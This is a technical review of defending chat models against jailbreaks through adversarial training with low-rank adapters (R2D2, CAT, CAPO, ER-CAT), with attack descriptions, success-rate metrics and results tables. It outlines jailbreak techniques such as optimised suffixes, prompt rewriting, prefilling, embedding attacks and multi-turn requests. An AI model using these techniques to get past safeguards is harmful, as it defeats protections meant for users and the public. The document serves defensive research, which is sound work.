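# Hardening Chat Models Against Jailbreaks with Low-Rank Adapters: Adversarial Training, Latent Adversarial Training and Circuit Breakers

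## Jailbreaks, adversarial training and low-rank adapters

Developers train chat models to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with a burglary or a weapon. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model answer a harmful request it would otherwise refuse. Jailbreaks for ChatGPT spread on social media soon after its release, and researchers have since tried to harden models against them with further training. In much of this work on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, researchers freeze the released model, attach a small add-on called a low-rank adapter (LoRA), and train only the adapter so that the model keeps refusing harmful requests under attack.

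Adversarial training trains a model on inputs or activations that an attacker has altered to make it fail. The attacker may change the text of the request or the vectors that represent its words. In latent adversarial training, it changes the activations inside the network. Circuit breakers also use low-rank adapters, but train them to disrupt the activations that produce harmful answers.

### How refusal training works and where it gives way

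A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and each choice depends on everything before it. Pretraining on a very large body of text gives the model its abilities. In safety training, developers then fine-tune it on example refusals and reward the replies that human raters prefer. The model learns a stock way of declining. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) reports that Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat opened 96.1% of its replies to 330 harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

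Whether a model refuses depends mostly on the opening words of its reply. Qi and colleagues tested the base version of the model, which has had no safety training, and found that forcing its replies to begin "I apologize, but I cannot" cut compliance with the instructions from 68.6% to 2.1%. In ordinary text, a refusal is rarely followed by the refused content, so the base model already tends to continue a refusal once it has begun. Safety training can therefore produce good scores on safety tests while changing little beyond the first few tokens. When the researchers compared the token probabilities of the chat and base models along a harmful answer, the two differed mostly at the start. They attribute this to the training data. People don't write examples in which an assistant starts a harmful answer and then breaks off, and reward training scores the model's own replies, which by that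 stage almost never begin harmfully. A jailbreak that gets the reply past its opening words therefore meets much less resistance afterwards.

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, offered two broader explanations of why jailbreaks work. The first is competing objectives. Developers train the same model to follow instructions and to be safe, and a prompt can set these aims against each other, for instance by telling the model to start its answer with a cheerful phrase that would make a refusal odd. The second is mismatched generalisation. Pretraining covers far more ground than safety training, so a model may understand a request in an unusual form, such as Base64 encoding, without having learned to refuse it in that form. Wei and colleagues built attacks on these two ideas, which succeeded on over 96% of the prompts they tested against GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, both long since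 superseded.

The two-part account remains a hypothesis. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the reasons for these failures as not sufficiently understood. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) tests mismatched generalisation by combining attack techniques that a model resists when each is used alone.

### The attacks

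Suppose, as a harmless stand-in, that a developer has trained a model never to name the murderer in a detective novel.

- An attacker can append an optimised suffix. The usual algorithm is greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which Andy Zou and colleagues introduced in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023). The attacker fixes a compliant opening ("Sure, the murderer is") and uses the model's gradients to find token swaps that make this opening more likely, over and over. The finished prompt is the original question followed by a run of near-gibberish.

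- A second language model can rewrite the request. In PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement) the attacking model proposes a prompt, sees the reply and revises, and might arrive at "I catalogue crime fiction for a library and need a full plot summary". TAP (Tree of Attacks) explores a branching tree of such rewrites. PAP, which is cheaper, runs through a set list of persuasion strategies: "My grandmother lost the last page and is desperate to know."

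- Prefilling skips the request and attacks the answer. The attacker types "The murderer is" as the first words of the model's own reply and lets the model carry on. Qi and colleagues found that harmful output from safety-trained models rose from near zero to over 50% as they prefilled more tokens.

- The attacker can optimise embeddings, the vectors a model looks up for each token before it does anything else. The question still reads "Who is the murderer?", but each word's vector has moved slightly, to a point that usually matches no word at all. Nobody can type such an input, so the attack requires running the model oneself.

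- A multi-turn attack spreads the request over a conversation. The attacker asks who had a key to the study, then whose alibi is false, and only at the end who that leaves.

The access each attack needs matters as much as its strength. Defenders in this literature either publish an open-weight model or serve a model through a chat interface or API. An attacker with only interface access can send rewritten prompts, hold long conversations, try suffixes optimised on another model, and prefill responses if the interface allows it. An attacker who has the weights can use every attack listed, with exact gradients and unlimited attempts.

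Anyone who has a model's weights can also retrain it. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful question-and-answer pairs, and the share of harmful replies rose from 1.5% to 87.9% after six gradient steps. Robustness to jailbreaks is therefore a narrower goal than keeping a published model harmless whoever uses it, and a defence that works against jailbreaks may do nothing to prevent harmful retraining.

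### Counting successes

The standard measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts that obtain a harmful answer. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, define it for an attack that produces test prompts $x_1, \dots, x_N$ aimed at a harmful behaviour $y$:

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c\big(f_T(x_i),\, y\big)$$

Here $f_T(x_i)$ is the first $T$ tokens of the model's reply, and $c$ is a judge that returns 1 if the reply exhibits the behaviour and 0 otherwise. Because the formula averages over test prompts, an attack that sends several prompts per request is scored on their average rather than on the best one. *MIXAT* (2025) proposed a stricter metric, the "at least one" rate (ALO-ASR), which counts a request as broken if any attack in a set breaks it.

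HarmBench is a collection of 510 harmful behaviours with a fixed evaluation procedure. Of these, 400 are text: 200 plain requests, 100 requests that come with a supporting passage, and 100 that ask for copyrighted material. The other 110 involve images. The designers reserve 410 behaviours for testing and forbid tuning an attack or a defence on them. They also fix the reply length $T$ at 512 tokens, because they found that reply length alone could change the measured attack success rate by up to 30%. This makes many comparisons between earlier papers unreliable. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026) still treats HarmBench as a standard.

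The judge, which decides whether an attack succeeded, deserves as much attention as the attack. An early example, *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023), counted an attack as successful if the reply contained none of a list of strings such as "I'm sorry", "As an AI" and "illegal". This rule counts a paragraph of nonsense as a success, and a complete set of instructions as a failure if it mentions that the act is illegal. Mazeika and colleagues instead fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model as a judge, using labels from GPT-4. It agreed with human labels 93.2% of the time, compared with 69.9% for phrase matching and 88.4% for an earlier GPT-4 prompt. This judge counts attempts, including malicious scripts full of bugs, so that a model doesn't look safe merely because it is incompetent.

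Mazeika and colleagues measured the 93.2% agreement rate on a set with roughly as many harmful replies as harmless ones. A hardened model produces very few harmful replies, so even a small false positive rate can account for most of its reported ASR. If a judge wrongly flags 4% of refusals and the model actually complies with 2% of requests, the reported ASR will be about 6%, and two thirds of it will be error.

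Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, scored their models with the GPT-4o-based StrongREJECT grader. After reading replies by hand, they estimated that in some cases most of the attacks the grader marked as successful may have been false positives, so their published attack success rates may be too high. A small difference between two hardened models, such as 1% against 3%, means little unless somebody has read the transcripts.

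### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Adversarial training comes from image classification, where tiny changes to the pixels can flip a classifier's answer. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, give the standard objective:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in T(x)} \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)\Big]$$

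In the inner maximisation, an attacker searches the allowed set $T(x)$ for the perturbation $\delta$ that maximises the model's loss $\mathcal{L}$ on each training example $x$ with correct answer $y$. In the outer minimisation, a defender adjusts the parameters $\theta$ to keep the loss low under these perturbations. For images, $T(x)$ usually contains every change of size at most a radius $\varepsilon$. The attacker finds a strong $\delta$ by projected gradient descent, which repeatedly takes a gradient step and shrinks the perturbation back inside the radius if it has left.

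Two things change when the model writes text. In a classifier the perturbation is supposed to leave the meaning alone, whereas a jailbreak may be any text whatever, so long as the harmful answer comes out. And the attacker of a chat model has something definite in mind. Making the refusal less likely achieves little if the model then produces rubbish. The attack is therefore targeted. It looks for the perturbation $\delta^*$ that makes one particular harmful answer $\hat{y}$ most likely, and the defender trains against that perturbation with a loss in three parts:

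$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{-\log f_\theta(y \mid x+\delta^*)}_{\text{toward}} \;+\; \underbrace{\log f_\theta(\hat{y} \mid x+\delta^*)}_{\text{away}} \;-\; \underbrace{\log f_\theta(y_u \mid x_u)}_{\text{utility}}$$

The toward term raises the probability of a safe reply $y$, typically a short refusal, when the model receives the attacked request. The away term lowers the probability of the harmful reply $\hat{y}$. The away term would not be enough alone, because the model can word the same instructions in many other ways, so the toward term trains it on what to say instead. The utility term uses ordinary questions $x_u$ with good answers $y_u$ and involves no attacker. Without it, training tends to drift to the simplest solution, which is to refuse everything.

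Strictly speaking, this is no longer a min-max problem, because the attacker and defender optimise different quantities. The attacker raises the probability of $\hat{y}$, while the defender's loss also includes terms for the refusal and the ordinary answers. It is still called a min-max problem.

### R2D2

Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense (R2D2), which Mazeika and colleagues published together with HarmBench, was the first adversarial training method to improve a chat model's robustness to a wide range of attacks. *Baseline Defenses* had earlier tried training on a fixed set of harmful prompts, with poor results. Mazeika and colleagues wanted an attack that adapted to the model as it changed, and chose GCG because it was the most effective against robust models such as Llama 2.

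GCG was too slow for generating attacks from scratch during adversarial training. One GCG prompt against a 7-billion-parameter model took about 20 minutes on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor. An R2D2 run uses 500 training steps with eight attacked prompts in each, so generating all 4,000 prompts from scratch would have taken more than 1,300 GPU-hours.

R2D2 avoids most of this by never starting over. It keeps a pool of 180 test cases, each consisting of a prompt and the harmful opening that the attack aims for. One training step goes as follows:

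1. Draw eight test cases from the pool.
2. Run five steps of GCG on each against the current model, continuing from wherever its suffix had got to.
3. Compute the toward loss, with one fixed refusal as the safe reply, and the away loss. R2D2 writes the away loss as $-\log(1 - f_\theta(\hat{y} \mid x))$, which also falls as the harmful opening becomes less likely.
4. Add the ordinary fine-tuning loss on UltraChat, a public set of conversations, and update the model on the sum.

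Every 50 steps, the method resets 20% of the pool to keep the suffixes varied. The whole run, starting from the base model Mistral 7B, took 16 hours on a machine with eight A100s, or 128 GPU-hours.

Against GCG the result was excellent. The natural comparison is Zephyr 7B, which starts from the same base model and a similar training recipe but whose developers trained it for helpfulness and did not train it to avoid harmful answers. Llama 2 7B Chat, which went through several rounds of manual red-teaming, is a useful second reference. These are success rates in percent, over HarmBench's 400 text behaviours:

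| Attack | Zephyr 7B | R2D2 | Llama 2 7B Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 69.5 | 5.5 | 32.5 |
| AutoDAN (evolved human-written jailbreaks) | 75.0 | 17.0 | 0.5 |
| PAP | 32.9 | 24.3 | 2.7 |
| PAIR | 58.8 | 48.0 | 9.3 |
| TAP | 66.5 | 60.8 | 9.3 |

R2D2 cut GCG's success rate by a factor of more than twelve but barely reduced TAP's. Llama 2 Chat is about six times as vulnerable to GCG, yet it resists every other attack in the table far better. Part of that gap must exist because R2D2 started from a base model without safety training. Still, a model that had learned to refuse harmful requests in general should not comply with politely reworded ones three times in five. Mazeika and colleagues noted that the gains were smallest for attacks unlike GCG, and suggested that training might need several different attacks at once.

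*MIXAT* later re-tested the R2D2 model and reports an ASR of 0 against GCG, as expected, but 7.5% against PAIR, 15% against TAP and 65% against PAP, nearly the reverse of the order in the HarmBench figures. The two evaluations evidently ran these attacks under different conditions, so their numbers are not directly comparable. Both show that R2D2 stops GCG but remains vulnerable to other attacks. In the *MIXAT* evaluation, at least one attack succeeded on 77.5% of the requests.

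R2D2 also made the model less helpful. The R2D2 model scored 6.0 on MT-Bench, a test of conversational ability, compared with 6.5 for Mistral's own instruction-tuned model. R2D2's creators took this as a sign that the model had kept its general performance, but Xhonneux and colleagues later found that it often refused harmless requests. They calculated that R2D2 training needed 299 times as many passes through the network as their own method, which perturbs embeddings instead of searching for text. Sheshadri and colleagues estimated that R2D2 used about 36 times as many GPU-hours as their latent adversarial training.

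### Low-rank adapters

Attacks that need less compute solved only part of the resource problem, because full fine-tuning also needs a lot of memory. It lets every weight of the model change, and the usual optimiser stores two running averages for each weight on top of the weight itself.

Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed to leave the original weights alone and learn only a compressed correction. Most of a transformer's parameters sit in large matrices that multiply the activation vectors passing through. Take one such matrix $W_0$, with $d$ rows and $k$ columns. LoRA freezes it and adds the product of two thin matrices, $B$ with $d$ rows and $r$ columns, and $A$ with $r$ rows and $k$ columns:

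$$h = W_0 x + \frac{\alpha}{r}\, B A x$$

Here $x$ is the input vector, $h$ is the output, and $\alpha$ is a constant that scales the correction. Training changes only $A$ and $B$. $A$ starts with random values and $B$ starts at zero, so the adapted model initially behaves exactly like the original.

The rank $r$ is the setting that matters most. The correction can respond to at most $r$ independent directions in the input and change the output along at most $r$ directions. Hu and colleagues hypothesised that adapting a model to a new task needs only a few directions, and found that on GPT-3, where the full rank is 12,288, a rank of one or two could be enough. Their tasks included classifying sentences and turning questions into database queries. Maintaining a refusal against an adversary is a different kind of task, and their result doesn't guarantee that the same ranks are enough for it.

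The saving is easy to work out. A full matrix has $d \times k$ entries and an adapter has $r(d + k)$. For a 4096 by 4096 matrix, a common size in models of seven or eight billion parameters:

- full fine-tuning trains 4096 × 4096 = 16,777,216 numbers;
- an adapter of rank 16 trains 16 × (4096 + 4096) = 131,072 numbers, about 0.8% as many.

The optimiser keeps running averages only for the trained parameters, so the memory they take shrinks in the same proportion. On GPT-3, Hu and colleagues reduced training memory from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes, and the adapter, at rank 4 on two matrices per layer, took up 35 megabytes. Training speed improved much less, because each step still runs forward and backward passes through the entire frozen network, as does each step of a gradient-based attack.

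After training, the developer can merge the adapter into the model by storing $W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$ as an ordinary matrix. The merged model has the same shape and speed as the original, and subtracting the adapter recovers the old weights. The developer can also keep the adapter in a separate file and load it alongside the frozen model. Hu and colleagues adapted only the attention matrices, one of the two main groups of matrices in each layer. Xhonneux and colleagues, who chose LoRA because full fine-tuning needed too much compute, put adapters on all the linear layers and stored the weights at 4-bit precision to save more memory.

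## Training against perturbed input embeddings

R2D2 uses most of its compute searching for adversarial text. Xhonneux and colleagues proposed continuous adversarial training (CAT) in 2024 to avoid that search. In CAT, the attacker changes the embedding vectors of the request rather than its words. A vector can move by any small amount in any direction, so the attacker can follow the model's gradient directly instead of testing hundreds of candidate tokens.

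### One training step of CAT

CAT starts from a model that already follows instructions, with LoRA adapters on all its linear layers. Each batch holds 64 examples: eight harmful requests from HarmBench's training set and 56 ordinary conversations from UltraChat. Every harmful request $x$ comes with a harmful answer $\hat{y}$ and a safe answer $y$, which is always "Sorry, I can't do that." One step then goes as follows:

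1. The model looks up an embedding vector for each token of the harmful request.

2. The attacker adds a small vector $\delta_i$ to each embedding and adjusts these vectors to make the harmful answer more likely. It does this ten times by projected gradient descent:
$$\delta^{t+1} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\Big[\delta^{t} + \eta \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{\delta} \log f_\theta(\hat{y} \mid x+\delta^{t})\big)\Big]$$
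Here $\eta$ is the step size, and $\Pi_\varepsilon$ shrinks any $\delta_i$ longer than $\varepsilon$ back to length $\varepsilon$.

3. The trainer holds the finished perturbation $\delta^*$ fixed and computes how likely the model now finds the refusal and the harmful answer.

4. The trainer computes the usual fine-tuning loss on the ordinary conversations, with no attack.

5. The optimiser updates the adapter, and nothing else, to lower the sum:
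$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[-\log f_\theta(y \mid x+\delta^*)\big]_{0.5} + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\log f_\theta(\hat{y} \mid x+\delta^*)\big]_{-5} - \log f_\theta(y_u \mid x_u)$$

R2D2 uses the same toward, away and utility terms. The radius $\varepsilon$ applies to each token's vector separately, and Xhonneux and colleagues set it relative to the average length of the model's embeddings. They used 0.05 for Mistral 7B and Llama 2 7B and 0.075 for Zephyr 7B. For the smaller models Gemma and Phi-3-Mini, the main text of their paper gives 0.1 and the appendix gives 0.3.

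The square brackets in the loss mark a cut-off. $[L]_c$ equals $L$ as long as the loss is above $c$. Below $c$ it becomes $0.999c + 0.001L$, which shrinks the gradient a thousandfold and in effect switches the term off. The away term needs this most, because the logarithm of a probability has no lower limit and the optimiser can always gain by making the harmful answer rarer still. In early experiments the away term took over the training, and the resulting models stopped answering harmless requests. If the loss is the log-probability of the whole answer, as the formula has it, the toward term switches off once the refusal has a probability of about 61%, and the away term once the harmful answer has dropped to about 0.7%. (The formula printed in the paper has the inequality the other way round, which would switch each term off while its loss was still high. The version here follows the description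 in the appendix.)

R2D2's away loss cannot fall below zero, so it needs no cut-off. Xhonneux and colleagues tried this loss with embedding attacks and could not find a model that was both robust and useful.

The ContinuousAT team does not state the rank of its adapters, but the sizes of the released files narrow it down. The adapter in *Zephyr-CAT*, released on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, takes up 671 megabytes. A rank-64 adapter on every linear layer of Zephyr's 32 blocks contains 167.8 million numbers, which take up the same space at 32 bits each. The adapter files for *Llama-2-7B-CAT* and *Phi-CAT*, 640 and 403 megabytes, also match rank 64 at 32 bits. Rank 128 at 16 bits would give the same sizes, so either rank is possible. At rank 64, the adapter has a little over 2% as many parameters as the model.

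On a single A100 processor, one weight update on Mistral took 3.2 seconds with CAT and 1,568 seconds with R2D2. A CAT run has 780 updates, which would take about 42 minutes. The published multiple of 299 deserves some caution because it compares R2D2 with CAPO, the variant described below, and uses R2D2 settings from a code repository, which specify 2,000 steps with 32 attacked prompts in each. The HarmBench paper describes 500 steps with eight prompts in each. With those settings, R2D2 still needs roughly 19 times as many passes through the network as CAPO and 44 times as many as CAT.

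### CAPO: the same attack with a preference loss

CAT needs ordinary conversations to stop the model from refusing everything. Xhonneux and colleagues also designed a variant without them, continuous adversarial preference optimisation (CAPO). It builds on preference training, in which the trainer gives a model two answers to the same prompt and teaches it to favour one. The attack is the same as in CAT. The loss depends on a single quantity:

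$$h = \log\frac{f_\theta(y \mid x+\delta^*)}{f_{\theta_0}(y \mid x)} - \log\frac{f_\theta(\hat{y} \mid x+\delta^*)}{f_{\theta_0}(\hat{y} \mid x)}$$

Here $f_{\theta_0}$ is the original model. So $h$ measures how much more the trained model favours the refusal over the harmful answer, while under attack, than the original model did without an attack. Training minimises $(h - \frac{1}{2\beta})^2$, where $\beta$ is a constant. With $\beta = 0.25$ the target is $h = 2$, meaning that the ratio of the refusal's probability to the harmful answer's should be about $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times what it was originally. (The paper's formula keeps a minus sign from an older loss, and taken literally it would drive $h$ away from the target.)

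The loss penalises overshooting the target as much as falling short, so suppressing the harmful answer past the target does not reduce it. Xhonneux and colleagues argue that the comparison with the original model also keeps the trained model close to it, and that this is why CAPO needs no utility data. The original model takes no extra memory, since switching the adapter off restores it. They give the original model the clean request because training became unstable when it received the attacked one.

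CAPO's loss includes no ordinary questions, so any protection for ordinary answers is indirect. On Phi-3-Mini, at least, the model trained with CAPO answered 90% of 40 harmless requests, compared with 65% for the model trained with CAT.

### Results in 2024

Xhonneux and colleagues tested the models on the first 40 requests of the HarmBench test set. The table gives attack success rates in percent. The last column is for an attack that puts 64 examples of compliant answers before the request.

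| Model | Training | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR | 64 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | none | 25 | 12.5 | 40 | 85 |
| Phi-3-Mini | CAT | 5 | 2.5 | 40 | 0 |
| Phi-3-Mini | CAPO | 0 | 0 | 0 | 17.5 |
| Gemma 2B | none | 70 | 12.5 | 27.5 | 42 |
| Gemma 2B | CAT | 5 | 5 | 15 | 0 |
| Gemma 2B | CAPO | 17.5 | 5 | 12.5 | 0 |
| Mistral 7B | none | 87.5 | 65 | 90 | 100 |
| Mistral 7B | CAT | 17.5 | 0 | 77.5 | 0 |
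| Zephyr 7B | none | 75 | 60 | 87.5 | 97.5 |
| Zephyr 7B | CAT | 5 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Zephyr 7B | R2D2 | 0 | 0 | 60 | 42.5 |
| Llama 2 7B | none | 42.5 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 2 7B | CAT | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

(The paper labels the Zephyr CAT row "CAPO", but its text and its lists of settings show that it belongs to CAT. The text also gives R2D2's PAIR rate as 40%, not 60%.)

Neither CAT nor CAPO trains on any of these attacks, so every column tests their models on held-out attacks. R2D2 does train on GCG, so its zero in the GCG column is not a held-out result. CAT cut GCG's success rate on all five models by a factor of five to fifteen. It did less well against PAIR, which still broke Phi-3-Mini as often as before and Mistral on more than three-quarters of requests. Zephyr, built on the same base model as Mistral, resisted PAIR much better. Its training radius was 50% larger, which may have helped,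 but Xhonneux and colleagues varied the radius only on Gemma.

Xhonneux and colleagues judged the replies behind the zeros in the last column by hand, because the text was sometimes so far from human language that the automatic judge was unreliable. The hardened models may therefore have resisted this attack partly by producing nonsense.

The team also noticed that HarmBench phrases nearly all its requests as commands ("Give instructions...") and worried that the models had learned to refuse a grammatical form, so they rewrote the requests politely. CAT cut the success rate of the polite requests from 52.5% to 0% on Zephyr, from 42.5% to 15% on Mistral and from 25% to 10% on Phi-3-Mini. On Gemma, CAPO seemed to make things worse, raising the rate from 5% to 10%, but with 40 requests that is a difference of two replies. The judge also wrongly labeled several harmful answers safe.

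Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, tested the released Zephyr adapter and also retrained CAT from the public code. On 40 HarmBench requests, GCG succeeded 15% of the time against the released adapter, 22.5% against the retrained one and 77.5% against the unprotected model. Xhonneux and colleagues had measured 5% for CAT. The 2026 sample excluded copyright requests, so the figures are not exactly comparable, but CAT's resistance to GCG looks weaker than the original table suggests.

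### Why perturbed vectors might protect against text

In adversarial training for images, the training and test perturbations usually come from the same set, so the classifier is trained on the kind of attack it will face. But CAT's perturbations only slightly shift the embeddings of the original words, and hardly any of the resulting embeddings correspond to real text. GCG instead adds a suffix of new tokens to the request, and PAIR replaces the request altogether. There is therefore no mathematical guarantee that robustness to CAT's perturbations carries over to jailbreaks someone could type.

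One possible explanation is that any successful jailbreak must shift the model's internal state from refusing to complying, and that perturbing the input embeddings can produce that shift with little compute. A model that learns to refuse despite the shift would then be protected regardless of what caused the shift. Xhonneux and colleagues did not test this mechanism directly, but four of their experiments provide indirect evidence about it.

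Training Gemma with the CAPO loss but no attack lowered GCG's success rate by only 2.5 points, compared with 52.5 points with the attack, so the gain comes from the perturbations rather than from more refusal training alone. Using a single large attack step instead of ten lowered GCG's success rate by 62.5 points, though it also reduced benchmark scores somewhat, so the training attack apparently does not need to be very precise.

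They also found a correlation of 0.99 between how well several Gemma models resisted embedding attacks and how well they resisted GCG. The p-value they give, 0.0075, implies only four data points, all from variants of one small model trained with one method, so the correlation is less impressive than it sounds.

Finally, they removed the radius limit and let the attacker move the embeddings any distance. The attack then broke every model. The adapter therefore makes the model resist modest displacements, but an attacker who can edit the embeddings freely still gets through.

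### Fu and Wang's theory

Fu and Wang (2026) gave the first mathematical account of this kind of training in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*. A real chat model is far too complicated to analyse, so Fu and Wang study a much smaller system whose training problem they can solve on paper. Their approach extends work on short and long jailbreak suffixes by Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*.

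Fu and Wang study in-context linear regression. Each prompt contains $N$ example vectors $x_i$ with labels $y_i = w^\top x_i$, followed by a new vector $x_q$. The hidden weights $w$ change from prompt to prompt, so the model must infer the rule from the examples to predict the label of $x_q$. The model is a single attention layer without the usual softmax non-linearity, preceded by a trainable embedding matrix $W$ that maps each $x_i$ to $W x_i$.

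The attacks in training and testing differ, just as they do for CAT:

- In training, the attacker adds a vector of length up to $\varepsilon$ to the embedding of every example, so as to make the squared error on the question as large as possible.
- In testing, the attacker changes the last $M$ examples themselves, before the embedding, by up to $\rho$ each. This stands in for a jailbreak suffix.

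Fu and Wang cannot minimise the training loss exactly, so they minimise an upper bound on it instead. The trained model's prediction then has a closed form:

$$\hat{y}_q = \frac{1}{N}\, Y X^\top W^\top \Big(W \Gamma \Lambda W^\top + \mathrm{Tr}(\Lambda)\,\varepsilon^2 I\Big)^{-1} W \Lambda\, x_q$$

$X$ and $Y$ contain the examples and their labels, $\Lambda$ is the covariance of the inputs, and $\Gamma$ depends only on $\Lambda$ and $N$. The radius $\varepsilon$ appears only inside the inverse. Increasing it makes the matrix in brackets larger and its inverse smaller, which shrinks the prediction towards zero, as the penalty term does in ridge regression. A predictor with smaller coefficients relies less on each example, so tampering with the examples changes its prediction less.

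The main theorem bounds the model's expected squared error under the test attack:

$$\mathcal{R}(\rho, M) \;\le\; \mathcal{O}\!\left(\frac{(1 + M\rho^2/N^2)\,\sum_i \sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4 + \varepsilon^4}\right) + \mathcal{O}(1)$$

The $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of $W$, which measure how strongly the embedding stretches its input in different directions, and $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest. The bound gets worse as the attacker alters more examples or makes larger changes to them, and better as the training radius grows. Fu and Wang thus answer the puzzle by proving that training against perturbations in embedding space helps against perturbations of the input.

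The bound is also lower when the singular values are closer together. For an embedding with singular values 1.5 and 0.5 and a radius of 0.5, the fraction without the attack factor is $5.125/0.125 = 41$. If both singular values are 1, which keeps the average the same, the fraction is 1.9. Raising the radius to 1 in the uneven case lowers the fraction from 41 to 4.8.

The theorem holds if the inputs follow a normal distribution, the labels contain no noise, training starts from a particular set of weights and proceeds in infinitely small steps, and the embedding has no more dimensions than the input. If the input is a one-hot vector representing a token, as Fu and Wang suggest, real models easily meet the last condition. Llama 2, for example, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and 4,096 embedding dimensions.

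Even in the small system, a falling upper bound doesn't prove that the error itself falls. The bound also depends on the singular values of the trained embedding, which may itself change with $\varepsilon$, and the theorem gives no formula for that change. In the proof, the constant at the end of the bound comes from the average square of the correct answer, which is the squared error of a model that always predicts zero. The closed form shows the model approaching that behavior as $\varepsilon$ grows. So the bound improves partly because the model stops using its prompt, the regression counterpart of a chat model that refuses everything. The theorem does not include a measure of helpfulness.

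The theorem's setting is much simpler than a chat model. The regression model has no refusals, no specific harmful answer for the attacker to aim at, no utility loss and no adapter. The test attack changes existing examples without appending or rewriting anything, so the theorem does not cover PAIR, the attack against which CAT was least reliable. Fu and Wang argue that linear attention behaves enough like standard attention to be informative. Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues (2025) provide some support in *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens*, where they found that adversarial training also made GPT-2-style transformers more robust on the same kind of regression task. That extends the finding to a realistic architecture, though not to language.

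The experiments with real models also do not settle how robustness depends on the radius. Xhonneux and colleagues report in their main text that larger radii made Gemma more robust and less useful, as the theory would predict, but their appendix describes the same plot as showing the opposite trend.

### ER-CAT

Fu and Wang turned the point about singular values into a training method, embedding-regularised CAT (ER-CAT). It adds one term to the CAT loss:

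$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ER-CAT}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CAT}} + \beta \sum_i \big(\sigma_i - \bar{\sigma}\big)^2$$

Here $\bar{\sigma}$ is the mean singular value of the model's embedding matrix, and $\beta$ is unrelated to CAPO's $\beta$. The term pulls large singular values down and small ones up. It can only work if training changes the embedding matrix, so Fu and Wang put a rank-1024 adapter on the embedding layer and rank-64 adapters on the query and key matrices of the attention layers. They trained their CAT baseline with the same adapters. Both methods ran for 60 steps with a radius of 0.05, ten attack steps, and looser cut-offs than the original ones (1.0 and −3.0), which had damaged helpfulness too much. Each run took less than 20 minutes.

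The tests used 100 harmful requests and six attacks. Four of the attacks append a 20-token suffix: GCG, BEAST, GCQ and a method by Zhu and colleagues that shares the name AutoDAN with the one above but is different. The other two are DeepInception, which is a fixed role-play prompt, and PAIR. The model received each jailbreak prompt five times. The table gives the average success rate in percent, with CAT before the slash and ER-CAT after it.

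| Model | GCG | BEAST | GCQ | AutoDAN (Zhu) | DeepInception | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 12.6 / 16.4 | 14.4 / 16.2 | 4.6 / 6.4 | 0.4 / 2.2 | 5.8 / 8.2 | 7.8 / 16.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 7.4 / 7.6 | 5.0 / 6.6 | 3.2 / 3.2 | 0.8 / 0.4 | 1.0 / 0.8 | 12.2 / 16.2 |
| Llama 2 7B | 23.6 / 15.6 | 17.2 / 10.4 | 8.0 / 1.2 | 4.0 / 0.4 | 8.0 / 2.0 | 13.4 / 4.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.4 / 2.4 | 4.4 / 9.0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 5.0 / 3.8 |
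| Qwen2.5 7B | 20.6 / 16.8 | 21.2 / 15.4 | 17.8 / 6.6 | 0 / 0 | 0.2 / 1.4 | 15.2 / 13.6 |
| Gemma 2B | 18.0 / 16.0 | 11.2 / 10.4 | 2.6 / 6.2 | 0.2 / 1.6 | 0.2 / 0 | 4.4 / 3.6 |

Averaged over all 36 combinations, the attacks succeeded 39.5% of the time against the original models, 7.6% against CAT and 6.7% against ER-CAT. Most of the reduction thus comes from CAT, and the results confirm on newer models that training against embedding attacks protects against real text attacks. ER-CAT was better than CAT in 18 of the 36 cases, worse in 13 and tied in five. Its advantage comes from Llama 2 and Qwen. On the other four models together, attacks succeeded slightly more often against ER-CAT (6.4%) than against CAT (5.2%). For Vicuna and Mistral, Fu and Wang base their case for ER-CAT on helpfulness, where it scored nearly twice as high as CAT.

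Averaging over five replies also overstates the robustness of both methods, since a real attacker can ask again. If an attack counts as successful when at least one of the five replies is harmful, GCG's success rate against the CAT-trained Vicuna rises from 12.6% to 31%.

The regulariser may not have caused the difference between the two methods, because Fu and Wang also gave the adversarial part of the loss different weights, 0.1 in ER-CAT and 0.5 in CAT. Cutting that weight to a fifth should by itself make a model more helpful and less resistant to attack, as happened with Vicuna and Mistral. It would not obviously explain why Llama 2 became more resistant to every attack.

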